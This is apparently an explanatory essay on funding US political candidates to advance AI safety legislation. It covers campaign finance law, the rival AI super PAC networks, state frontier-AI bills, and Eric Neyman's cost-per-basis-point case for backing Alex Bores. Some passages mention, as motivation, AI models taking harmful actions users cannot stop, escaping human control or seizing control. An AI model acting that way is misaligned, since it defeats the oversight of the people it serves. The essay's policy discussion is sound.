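# Supporting political candidates to advance AI safety legislation: the arguments and the evidence

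## How American campaign money works and who spends it on AI policy

Supporting political candidates to advance AI safety legislation means giving money or time to candidates who promise to regulate the most capable AI systems. The practice is recent and mostly American. Two rival networks of political committees formed ahead of the 2026 elections to Congress, one seeking stronger safeguards and the other seeking lighter, uniform national rules. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reported in July that the two networks had, by their own totals, raised more than $200 million combined. Among people who want the safeguards, some consider such spending an unusually good use of a donor's money, while others consider it wasteful or even harmful.

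The systems in question are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. People might misuse such a model, for instance to mount cyberattacks or build a biological weapon, or the model might take harmful actions that its users did not intend and cannot stop. Anthropic (2026), a company that builds frontier models, described both dangers when it announced a political donation in February 2026. Some donors worry about a larger danger, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The state laws passed so far address less extreme events, ones that kill many people or do damage on the order of a billion dollars.

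Supporters of legislation argue largely from timing. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that the United States had no official guardrails and no prospect of a federal framework. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has since run for Congress, made a similar case in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*. He said governments have a limited time to shape the technology because companies' practices become hard to change, and he pointed to social media, where legislators are trying to add rules ten or twenty years late.

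### Three state bills

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, so existing legislation comes from the states. California's legislature passed the most demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He then convened a panel of experts to advise on an alternative.

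SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the earlier bill's transparency requirements but drops much of the rest, including the requirements for audits and a shutdown capability. Large frontier developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Tech Brew described the law as the first in the country to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models.

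New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, three months earlier. Bores, its co-author and a Democratic member of the State Assembly, sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and revised it through several rounds of their comments. The version that passed required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing a model that posed a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Bores considered this light-touch because companies would design their own plans, but venture capital firms and industry groups lobbied against it. New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, through a procedure called chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul did so, and according to CNBC she persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and cut the penalties, which brought the text closer to California's. She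 signed it in December 2025. Leading the Future, the industry-funded network, supported the final law but still campaigned against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

### Why preemption divides the spenders

Congress can displace state laws on a subject by passing a federal one, which is called preemption. CNBC identifies preemption as the biggest difference between the two networks. A single act of Congress could void both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whether or not it replaced them with comparable duties.

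Two attempts to limit state AI laws failed in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. In December 2025, President Trump then issued an executive order meant to keep states from applying their own AI rules (Schouten, 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*). An executive order is weaker than a statute, and Republican leaders still want a statute. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do."

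The networks' stated positions are closer than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future asks for a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS describes as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, denies that it opposes state laws and cites its support for the final RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that federal preemption of state laws would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive approach. Anthropic opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards." Even Bores agrees that fifty different rules in fifty states forever would be bad. He wants to start with the states because they act faster, noting that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much federal safety law Congress must enact before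 it preempts state laws.

### Primaries and safe seats

A candidate for Congress usually has to win two elections. Voters choose each party's candidate in the primary, and those candidates face each other in the general election in November. Many districts lean so heavily toward one party that its candidate is almost sure to win in November. In these safe seats, the primary decides who takes office.

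Outside money goes to these contests for that reason. When Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described all three districts as reliably Republican and outside spending in the primaries as potentially decisive. Bores ran in a crowded Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, puts the two networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million and Leading the Future's spending on general elections at $7.4 million as of 26 October. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win.

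### The legal channels

American rules on political money depend on who receives it and who controls how it is spent. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers them for federal races, and the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, polices the political activity of non-profits.

A direct contribution goes to a candidate's own campaign, which can spend it as the candidate wishes. The FEC's *Contribution limits* sets the 2025–26 cap at $3,500 per person per election. The primary and general election count separately, so a donor can give $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both. A candidate who loses the primary must refund general-election contributions or get the donors' agreement to another lawful use. Because of the caps, raising a large sum this way takes many donors acting together. For example, Bloomberg reporters found in federal records that Anthropic employees had given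 Bores $168,500 by February 2026 (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Los Angeles Times). Under the $7,000 limit, that total requires at least 25 donors.

Companies may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, but they may sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions from employees and passes them on to candidates in capped amounts. Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that AnthroPAC will give to both parties and that each employee may contribute up to $5,000 a year.

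A super PAC may raise and spend without limit because it gives candidates nothing and runs its own campaign for or against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces the origin of super PACs in 2010 to the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United*, which permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and to a later case, *SpeechNow*. A super PAC's spending must be independent, which the FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines as paying for a message that expressly urges a candidate's election or defeat, without consulting or cooperating with the candidate. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations as barred from contributing. The ban on contractors matters to any AI company that sells to the government.

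Super PACs must report their donors. But if the donor is another organisation, the public may never learn who first supplied the money, as the Congressional Research Service points out. That organisation is often a 501(c)(4) group, a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. It may do some election work so long as this is not its "primary" activity, which lawyers have usually taken to mean that election work must make up less than half its spending, according to *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, an investigation by the AI policy newsletter Transformer. It generally need not name its donors. It can also run "issue ads" that praise or criticise a politician by name. As NOTUS explains, if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group need only tell the tax authority each year how much it raised in total. (Broadcast ads that name a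 candidate shortly before an election must also be reported to the FEC.) Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging viewers to call and ask him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Transformer notes that this does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, though a viewer might well take it for a campaign ad.

Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, and in exchange the charity may not support or oppose any candidate. It can publish research and, within limits, lobby for a bill. A charity whose staff want to work in elections therefore needs a separate organisation with separate money.

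The remaining route for campaign money is through political parties. On 30 June 2026, midway through the campaign, the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates, ruling six to three in *NRSC v. FEC*. The 2026 caps had been between $65,300 and $130,600 for a House race and up to $4 million for a Senate race, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits*. The majority held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). It thought the rules still in place were enough to do that: the caps on gifts to candidates, the public disclosure of donations, and the rule that a gift to a party earmarked for a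 candidate counts against the donor's cap for that candidate.

The limits on coordination by individuals and super PACs still stand, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties*. The ruling changes little for an AI safety donor who favours one candidate. That donor can give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year, but the party decides which candidates to help.

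### Leading the Future

Two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, lead the super PAC Leading the Future. Among its affiliates, Think Big spends on Democratic races, American Mission spends on Republican ones, and Build American AI, a non-profit, runs advocacy. The group says it will back candidates of either party who favour a single national approach to AI regulation, which it argues is important for jobs and competition with China. It uses the same method as Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in 2024, for which Vlasto also does communications work. The advertisements are about issues that voters in the district already care about, such as living costs or immigration, and may not mention AI.

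The network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The super PAC's own filing, which NOTUS examined, shows $50.3 million, nearly all of it from four people who gave $12.5 million each. They were OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, and a company of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 to American Mission. The remaining $74 million or so of the announced total does not appear in the super PACs' filings. Some of it presumably went to Build American AI, which does not have to report its donors, and some may have been pledged but not yet paid.

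Another $25 million arrived in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from a16z and its two founders. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the network claimed a total of more than $140 million at that point. The main super PAC still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The latest figure for the whole network, reported second-hand by Bot Mutiny, is $34 million in late October.

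Schouten reports that Brockman also donated outside this network, giving MAGA Inc., the super PAC aligned with President Trump, $25 million in September 2025, almost a quarter of what it raised between July and late December. Brockman described his political activity as support for "policies that advance American innovation."

### Public First Action

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Its structure is the reverse of Leading the Future's, with a 501(c)(4) group at the centre and three super PACs around it. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan. Anthropic's February announcement lists the group's priorities as transparency from frontier developers, a federal framework that does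 not preempt state laws without stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*), but nobody outside the group can check that figure. Anthropic has disclosed that it gave the group $20 million in February. On 21 July it announced another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026), which would take the claimed total past $100 million.

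Neither gift may pay for election work. At first almost nobody outside the two organisations knew this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) was typical of the February coverage, and Anthropic's own post was vague about the restriction. The company disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. In its July post, the company says both donations support public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, quotes a company spokesperson saying the same about the second gift.

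The restriction matters less than it may seem to, because it applies only to Anthropic's money. Public First Action can spend that money on issue advertising and save its other gifts for elections. The tax rule also limits election work to a share of a group's total spending, so spending $40 million on other activity raises the amount the group may lawfully put into campaigns. Before the June fundraising announcement, Transformer called the group "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger." That description fits less well now, though it is hard to say how much less without knowing how much unrestricted money the group holds.

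Campaign filings identify some of the donors. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Public First PAC passed nearly all of the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which also received almost $10 million from Public First Action. The filings do not name the individuals behind that larger sum. Every company in this section has a commercial interest in the rules, Anthropic as much as a16z, an investor in OpenAI.

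The table gives each committee's position at the end of June, mostly from Axios's reading of the filings.

| Committee | Legal form | Role | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Centre of its network | $31.5 million in cash |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Democratic races | Received $10 million in the quarter |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Republican races | Received $10 million in the quarter |
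| Build American AI | Non-profit | Advocacy | Not public |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) group | Centre of its network | Not public; Carson claimed over $50 million in cash in the spring |
| Jobs and Democracy | Super PAC | Democratic races | About $1.3 million in cash |
| Public First | Super PAC | Both parties | About $494,000 in cash |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC | Republican races | Nearly $315,000 in cash |

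### Smaller and newer groups

Meta has concentrated on state politics, announcing $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another called the American Technology Excellence Project. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group backed by White House adviser David Sacks, plans to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

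Democratic organisers have founded a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance, with support from tech workers. It campaigns for strict AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June.

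## The case for electing a legislator who champions AI safety

The most detailed argument for giving to candidates concerns the capped contributions that any citizen or permanent resident can make, although super PACs and non-profits spend most of the money in this field. Eric Neyman, who trained in theoretical computer science and had written about political donations for several years, published the argument on 20 October 2025, the day Alex Bores announced his run for Congress. He was writing for people in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and time do the most good. Neyman ranked a gift to Bores among the best opportunities he had seen for reducing existential risk from AI and said he would give the maximum of $7,000. He included his calculations so that readers could substitute their own numbers.

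The argument depends on the difference between a legislator who would vote for an AI safety bill and a champion, who makes the issue a personal priority and uses their influence to advance it. Neyman's evidence that Bores was a champion came from the RAISE Act. In New York, a bill gets a vote only if the leaders of the two chambers schedule one. Most members supported the RAISE Act, but technology companies were lobbying hard against it and implicitly threatening to spend money against anyone who helped it pass. Neyman thought this opposition would ordinarily have stopped the bill, and that Bores saved it by using up goodwill he had built with the leaders. Bores also knew the text well enough to defend it under hostile questioning, which Neyman considered rare even among sponsors of AI bills.

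### How a seat could lower the risk

A new member of the House has one vote in 435, so the case for Bores rests on other kinds of influence. One is influence over federal spending. Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion each year, and individual members can often steer a small fraction of it. Neyman thought a member whose first priority was AI safety could plausibly secure $1 billion for it, one seven-thousandth of the total. He put the expected gain for technical safety research at around $50 million a year, or $100 million over a two-year term, counting only money the field would not otherwise receive.

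Congress may also write a broad AI law in which safety is a minor concern, as the dispute over preemption suggests. A member who understands the subject could add safety provisions to such a law, or narrow a badly drafted safety bill to the risks that matter most. Neyman thought Bores might be the only member of Congress with both the expertise and the inclination to do this. He expected colleagues to listen to Bores but not always defer to him.

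He did not think Congress could pass a major AI safety law in 2025. But the public might become more frightened of AI, or a president more favourable to regulation might take office in 2029. Bores, who had said he would pursue AI safety in Congress, could then sponsor a federal counterpart to California's SB 1047.

Some House members go on to higher office. Neyman estimated that, if Bores won, he would have a 4% chance of eventually becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. A commerce secretary, for example, could have considerable influence over an administration's AI policy.

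Finally, a victory over well-funded opposition might encourage other legislators to sponsor similar bills and people who work on AI safety to run for office. Neyman gave this more weight in his April 2026 *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. Friends in Washington had told him that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions for fear of Leading the Future, and he expected a Bores win to weaken that fear. He also thought the attacks had made Bores prominent enough to influence House Democrats' AI policy in his first term. A defeat, however, could make legislators more afraid.

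### What a win would be worth

To put a number on the value of a win, Neyman started with the whole American government. He judged existential risk to be about 5 percentage points lower if the government's decisions on AI are generally wise than if they are generally unwise. Congress matters less than the executive branch, so he gave it a tenth of the government's weight, which makes the quality of its decisions worth half a percentage point. He guessed that having Bores there would make Congress 2% better on AI. That brings the figure down to a hundredth of a percentage point, or one basis point. He then doubled it, because he expected about half of Bores's effect to come from offices he might hold later:

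5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or two basis points.

A win would thus lower existential risk by one part in five thousand. If the risk were 10%, it would fall to 9.98%.

The 2% is a large share for one person. An equal share among the 535 voting members of Congress would be just under 0.2%, so Neyman in effect assumes that Bores, as a champion of AI safety, would have about ten times the average member's influence on AI. Doubling the estimate to account for higher office is also a bold assumption. The chances of higher office add up to about 10%, so those offices would have to matter roughly ten times as much as the House seat, on average, to contribute an equal amount. That is easy to believe of a president but less obvious for a governor, although Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows how much one governor can do.

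### What it costs to make a win more likely

Bores was running in a safe Democratic seat, so only the primary mattered. Extra advertising changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise lose by fewer votes than the advertising brings in. Neyman therefore needed to estimate the probability of a narrow loss and the cost of gaining each additional vote through advertising.

To estimate the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than a thousand votes, Neyman began with a rough model in which the winner's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance that it is below one point. Bores was one of three main candidates, so he would finish in the top two about two-thirds of the time and lose in half of those cases. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A more elaborate model, which drew random vote shares around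 Neyman's guesses for each candidate, gave 1.45%. About 90,000 people usually vote in this primary, so a thousand votes is slightly more than one point, and Neyman settled on 1.6%.

He started from a cost of $100 per vote in a typical congressional primary, then tripled it because New York advertising is expensive and he expected the campaign to be well funded already. At $300 each, a thousand votes cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point.

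Besides paying for advertising, early donations can help a candidate win endorsements, because politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who might win and treat fundraising totals as a sign of strength. A large early total can also persuade potential rivals not to run. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money, and he used the low end of the range because operatives have an incentive to hurry donors. He counted a dollar given in 2025 as worth two given later, and a dollar given on launch day as worth 2.5, since campaigns publicise their first-day totals. Dividing the cost per point by 2.5 gives about $75,000 for launch-day donations.

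Neyman's last adjustment was for opposition that the donations might provoke. He thought Leading the Future would probably enter the race however much Bores raised. He estimated that an extra $1 million for Bores would lead the group to spend about $340,000 more on average, either because it entered a race it would have skipped or because it spent more in one it would have entered anyway. He valued a super PAC's dollar at a quarter of an early direct contribution, because super PACs cannot coordinate with campaigns and their spending does little to attract endorsements. The opposition would therefore cancel 8.5% of a donation's value, which he rounded up to 10%. His final estimate of the cost was about $85,000 per point for money given on launch day and $105,000 for money given later in 2025. He gave even odds that the true launch-day cost was between $40,000 and $170,000.

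The refund rule makes the general-election half of a $7,000 gift relatively cheap for donors, because the campaign can include the whole sum in its early totals even if it later refunds that half. Neyman thought Bores had only a 20% chance of winning, so he gave donors an 80% chance of getting that half back.

### Cost per basis point

At $85,000 per percentage point, a hundred points of win probability cost $8.5 million. A win would lower existential risk by two basis points, so each basis point of reduction costs about $4.25 million. One reader of the post compared this with $100 million per basis point, a threshold he had seen others use for a good bet. On the same figures, a single $7,000 gift on launch day would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by about one in six million.

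If the catastrophe were the death of all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by two basis points would save 1.6 million lives in expectation, at about $5 each. This is why Neyman thought the gift compared well even with donations outside AI safety, and even without counting future generations.

The table changes one input at a time, usually by a factor of ten, and keeps Neyman's values for the others. The multipliers for other offices and for launch-day money are too small for a tenfold cut to make sense, so the table removes them instead.

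| Input | Neyman's figure | Changed to | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | $4.25 million |
| Difference wise government makes to the risk | 5% | 0.5% | $42.5 million |
| Congress's share of that | 10% | 1% | $42.5 million |
| Improvement from one member | 2% | 0.2% | $42.5 million |
| Multiplier for other offices | 2 | 1 | $8.5 million |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | 0.16% | $42.5 million |
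| Cost of a vote | $300 | $3,000 | $42.5 million |
| Multiplier for launch-day money | 2.5 | 1 | About $10.6 million |
| Value lost to provoked opposition | 10% | 100% | The gift has no effect |

The estimate still meets the $100 million bar after any single tenfold error except the last. Two tenfold errors together would raise the cost to $425 million, which is too high. The cut to the improvement from one member is especially plausible, because 0.2% is roughly what Bores would contribute if he had only an average member's influence.

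### Other uses of the money

The case also depends on what else a donor's money could do. Neyman made the strong claim that wealthy funders had already paid for the best technical safety research, leaving weaker projects for the next donor. The essay *Stop donating to AI safety research* makes a related argument for moving money from research charities to underfunded 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, even though donors lose the tax deduction.

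Neyman's closest comparison was with programmes that train people for government work on AI. He guessed that $500,000 to $1 million could create one career in AI governance that would not otherwise exist, so $8.5 million would create about ten. He thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less. He rated supporting Bores two to three times better than the next best political option, building relationships with sitting members of Congress. That December, Neyman estimated that a donation to Bores did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing AI systems from seizing control, he put the ratio at about 10.

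For those donors, a ratio of 10 is a harder test than the $100 million bar. If Neyman overestimated Bores's influence tenfold, supporting Bores has no advantage over supporting an ordinary AI safety charity.

Large funders cannot make all of these gifts themselves, as Ozy Brennan explains in *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025). The billionaire Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving, the foundation behind more than half of effective altruist funding, but he can give a candidate no more than anyone else can. A super PAC can spend more, but Brennan points out that candidates get cheaper advertising rates and can plan around their own polling.

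*Coming Around To Political Donations* (Jeff Kaufman, 2026) describes how this argument changed Kaufman's plans for giving. He and his wife had donated to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate with a background in pandemic preparedness, who lost. Kaufman learned from this to check early whether voters like a candidate, for example by asking whether the person has already won local office, as Bores had. He read Neyman's analysis, talked to friends and briefly to Bores, and donated to Bores. He later gave to several other candidates and concluded that political donations should become his main form of giving, because most charitable money legally cannot go to candidates.

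Brennan doubts the arithmetic more than Neyman does, writing that "No one knows how much it costs to flip a vote". A reader of Brennan's post accepted that strong candidates deserved support but saw no case that funding them was a better use of money than funding AI safety groups or malaria nets. Neyman tries to put numbers on that comparison, at least within AI safety.

Neyman's second choice was Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and who announced a run for Congress two days after Bores did. Mission Local (2026) reports that Wiener took up AI safety in 2023 after meeting San Franciscans who feared that models might soon create bioweapons or escape human control. In *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), Neyman rated a launch-day donation to Wiener 75% as valuable as one to Bores. Wiener was challenging Nancy Pelosi, the former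 House Speaker, who had not yet said whether she would retire. Neyman gave him a 45% chance of winning if she retired and 10% if she ran again. He expected Wiener to prioritize housing in Congress unless AI became a major public issue, but thought him more likely than Bores to reach higher office.

### Measurements and guesses

Everything in the cost estimate is judgement to some degree, except the contribution cap, which is set by law, and turnout, which comes from past elections. Even turnout is uncertain. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, confirmed the figure of 90,000 for the three most recent primaries but found only 45,000 voters in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016.

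Dickens rebuilt that part of Neyman's work in Squiggle, a tool for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. He thought the structure was reasonable and left it almost unchanged. The cost of a vote affected the result most, and his own range for it spanned a factor of ten. Next were the multiplier for early money and the discount for provoked opposition, which he called "completely made up". He suspected the opposition discount was too low but had no evidence for a better number. His middle range for the cost of a point, $36,000 to $380,000, is wider than Neyman's but includes Neyman's central estimate. Independent evidence on the cost of a vote, which a later section covers, matters more here than refining the model further.

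Neyman considered his estimate of the cost much more precise than his estimate of what a win is worth, but equally important. Dickens did not check the estimate of a win's worth. He wrote that a full analysis would have to show how representatives affect which AI safety laws pass and how those laws reduce the risk, which he found much harder to estimate. The 5%, 10% and 2% figures do not come from any election or experiment. Research on what individual legislators achieve could inform the 2%, but the 5% depends on how dangerous AI is and how much good policy would help, and informed people disagree widely about both.

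### Whether multiplying guesses misleads

The value estimate multiplies four guesses, so their errors compound. Suppose each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four guesses are three times too high, the product is 81 times too high, and the cost per basis point rises to about $344 million. It is hard to assume the errors are independent, because one person chose all the numbers after becoming enthusiastic about the candidate. Selection adds to the problem, because Neyman recommended Bores for coming out ahead of many alternatives, and the option that scores highest is often one whose errors happened to be favourable.

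The usual defence is that donors who refuse to multiply their guesses together still make the same guesses without writing them down. Someone who funds safety research also assumes that the research will affect how companies build AI, and by how much. Some of the uncertainty also cancels when donors compare similar options. If wise government makes less difference than Neyman thinks, training people for government is worth less as well, so his preference for Bores over governance careers can survive an error in the 5% estimate. His preference for Bores over technical research would not survive the same error, because much of that research would be useful whatever Congress does. The guesses could also be too low. With uncertainty this wide, a modest chance that Bores would be very influential could account for much of his expected value.

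I find the sign of the estimate harder to defend than its size.

Neyman's formula multiplies only positive numbers, so it can't account for a legislator who makes matters worse. Yet he acknowledges a dispute over whether SB 1047 did more harm than good. Some people argue that it did, because it provoked the technology industry into opposing all AI safety legislation. Others, including Neyman with some hesitation, think the bill helped because later bills such as the RAISE Act used its ideas.

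People also disagree about which laws would help. One commenter on the October post wanted governments to ban frontier AI development until someone finds a way to make it safe. He worried that Bores, who has called safety measures good for innovation, might resist a ban more firmly than an average Democrat. To a donor who shares that view, electing Bores could make modest rules more likely but strict ones less likely.

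The value of a win also depends on what would happen without it. In a safe seat, another Democrat would take office instead and probably cast many of the same votes, so the 2% can include only what Bores would add beyond that person. If he won, New York's legislature would also lose its leading advocate of AI safety, at a time when only states were passing such laws. Neyman later added this kind of loss to his analysis of Wiener, who could have stayed in the California Senate for two more years. He had also left out the stronger ties that donations would build with Wiener if he lost and stayed in the state senate, and he thought this almost cancelled out the loss.

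### The cost of a point and the cost of a seat

Neyman said explicitly that giving Bores $8.5 million would not guarantee a win. His $85,000 figure is the cost for a marginal donation, added to what the campaign would raise anyway, and that cost rises as a campaign runs out of cheap ways to reach voters. By April 2026, with far more money in the race than he had expected, his estimate implied a cost about four times as high, though part of that increase came from the end of the advantage of giving early.

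*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts outside spending on the race at more than three times the $8.5 million. Bores still lost the primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The loss does not refute a forecast that gave him a 20% chance, but it does show that the cost of gaining one point is a poor guide to the cost of winning a seat.

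The opposition also spent more than Neyman had allowed for. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, according to an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, while Neyman had pictured about $2 million. However, this spending counts against the donations to Bores only to the extent that they caused it. Leading the Future described its campaign as a response to the RAISE Act, so it might have spent about as much if Bores had raised less. Neyman assumed that a dollar spent by a super PAC has a quarter of the effect of a dollar contributed early to a candidate, so each early dollar given to Bores would have had to provoke four dollars of opposition spending to cancel its effect completely.

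Marginal cost is still the right measure for someone deciding where to give $7,000, because a donation of that size changes a candidate's chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It would also equal the average cost of a win for donors who could spread their money over a hundred similar races, but Neyman did not think such races existed. He expected an opportunity as good as supporting Bores about once every two years.

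## The case for using campaign money to influence sitting legislators

Neyman measured a donation's value mostly by the chance that it would change who won. Campaign money can also influence sitting legislators, who will cast most of the votes on AI bills because incumbents usually win re-election. A legislator who sees a colleague attacked over an issue may avoid that issue. Legislators may also give donors more time than they give other constituents. Many AI safety advocates believe the industry is using the fear of attack against them, and some donate to candidates partly to counteract it.

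### How deterrent spending works

Deterrent spending is spending against one politician meant mainly to change how others behave. A super PAC picks a target who is closely identified with the position it wants to discourage and who might well lose anyway. It then spends heavily and visibly, usually attacking whatever voters dislike most about the target, which may be unrelated to the issue. If the target loses, the group claims credit, whether or not its ads made the difference. Consultants and party staff then warn their candidates against taking the position.

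Tom Smith, a volunteer for Alex Bores, described this process shortly before the New York primary in June 2026. He said a super PAC that opposes several underdogs who then lose can convince political professionals that defying it means losing a race. He thinks this works because people infer too much from wins and losses, and few follow campaigns closely enough to judge a strategy by anything else.

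Threatening legislators is much cheaper than defeating them. Suppose an intimidating campaign costs $10 million. The $140 million that Leading the Future claimed to have raised by the spring of 2026 would pay for 14 such campaigns, enough to target fewer than 3% of the 535 voting members of Congress. But the group can reserve its money for whoever leads on a bill, so potential champions have much more to fear than members who would quietly vote yes. The threat also weakens when many legislators sponsor a bill together, because the group can't afford to attack them all.

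*Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, an October 2025 essay based on conversations with political consultants, traces the AI industry's method to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. AIPAC raised $87 million in 2024 and would put $10 million into an obscure House race to defeat a critic of Israel. Politicians knew this, so the threat was usually enough. Other interest groups mostly gave to safe incumbents, or to both sides in close races, and hoped for goodwill. The cryptocurrency industry then adopted AIPAC's approach with about three times as much money.

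### Fairshake and Katie Porter

Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House, ran for an open Senate seat in California in 2024. She was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the crypto industry's toughest critics. Warren was also up for reelection that year, but her seat was fairly safe, and the industry's supporters admitted they would probably not unseat her. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Titans Threaten to Unleash War Chest on Hostile Lawmakers* (2024), they planned to use Porter's defeat to pressure Warren's more vulnerable allies.

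The industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $10,044,813 against Porter, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024*. Its ads were about her character. One accused her of taking money from banks, drug companies and oil companies while claiming she didn't, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). Google took down one of the ads for breaking its advertising rules.

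California sends the top two candidates in its primary to the general election, whatever their party. Porter finished a distant third, behind the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey. The Columbian's *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* reports Fairshake's boast that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress". Porter blamed billionaires who had spent millions "to rig this election", which supported Fairshake's account.

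The head of the Blockchain Association, an industry trade group, then made the warning explicit, telling Bloomberg that teaming up with Warren "is going to make your election much more difficult". Fairshake had plenty of money left to act on such threats. Fortune's *Coinbase donates 25 million to super PAC Fairshake* (2024) put its total for that year's elections at $161 million in early June, when it had spent $11.3 million, nearly all of it against Porter.

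Nobody can show that Porter would have done better without the ads. Dennis Kelleher, who runs a group that favours stricter financial regulation, told Bloomberg that "wherever crypto spends a penny, they will claim they have influenced the outcome". Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat and frequent critic of crypto, also thought the industry's effect on elections was probably overstated. But he thought this mattered less than the "shot across the bow" to the 430 or so members whose races Fairshake had not entered.

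### What Congress's crypto votes can show

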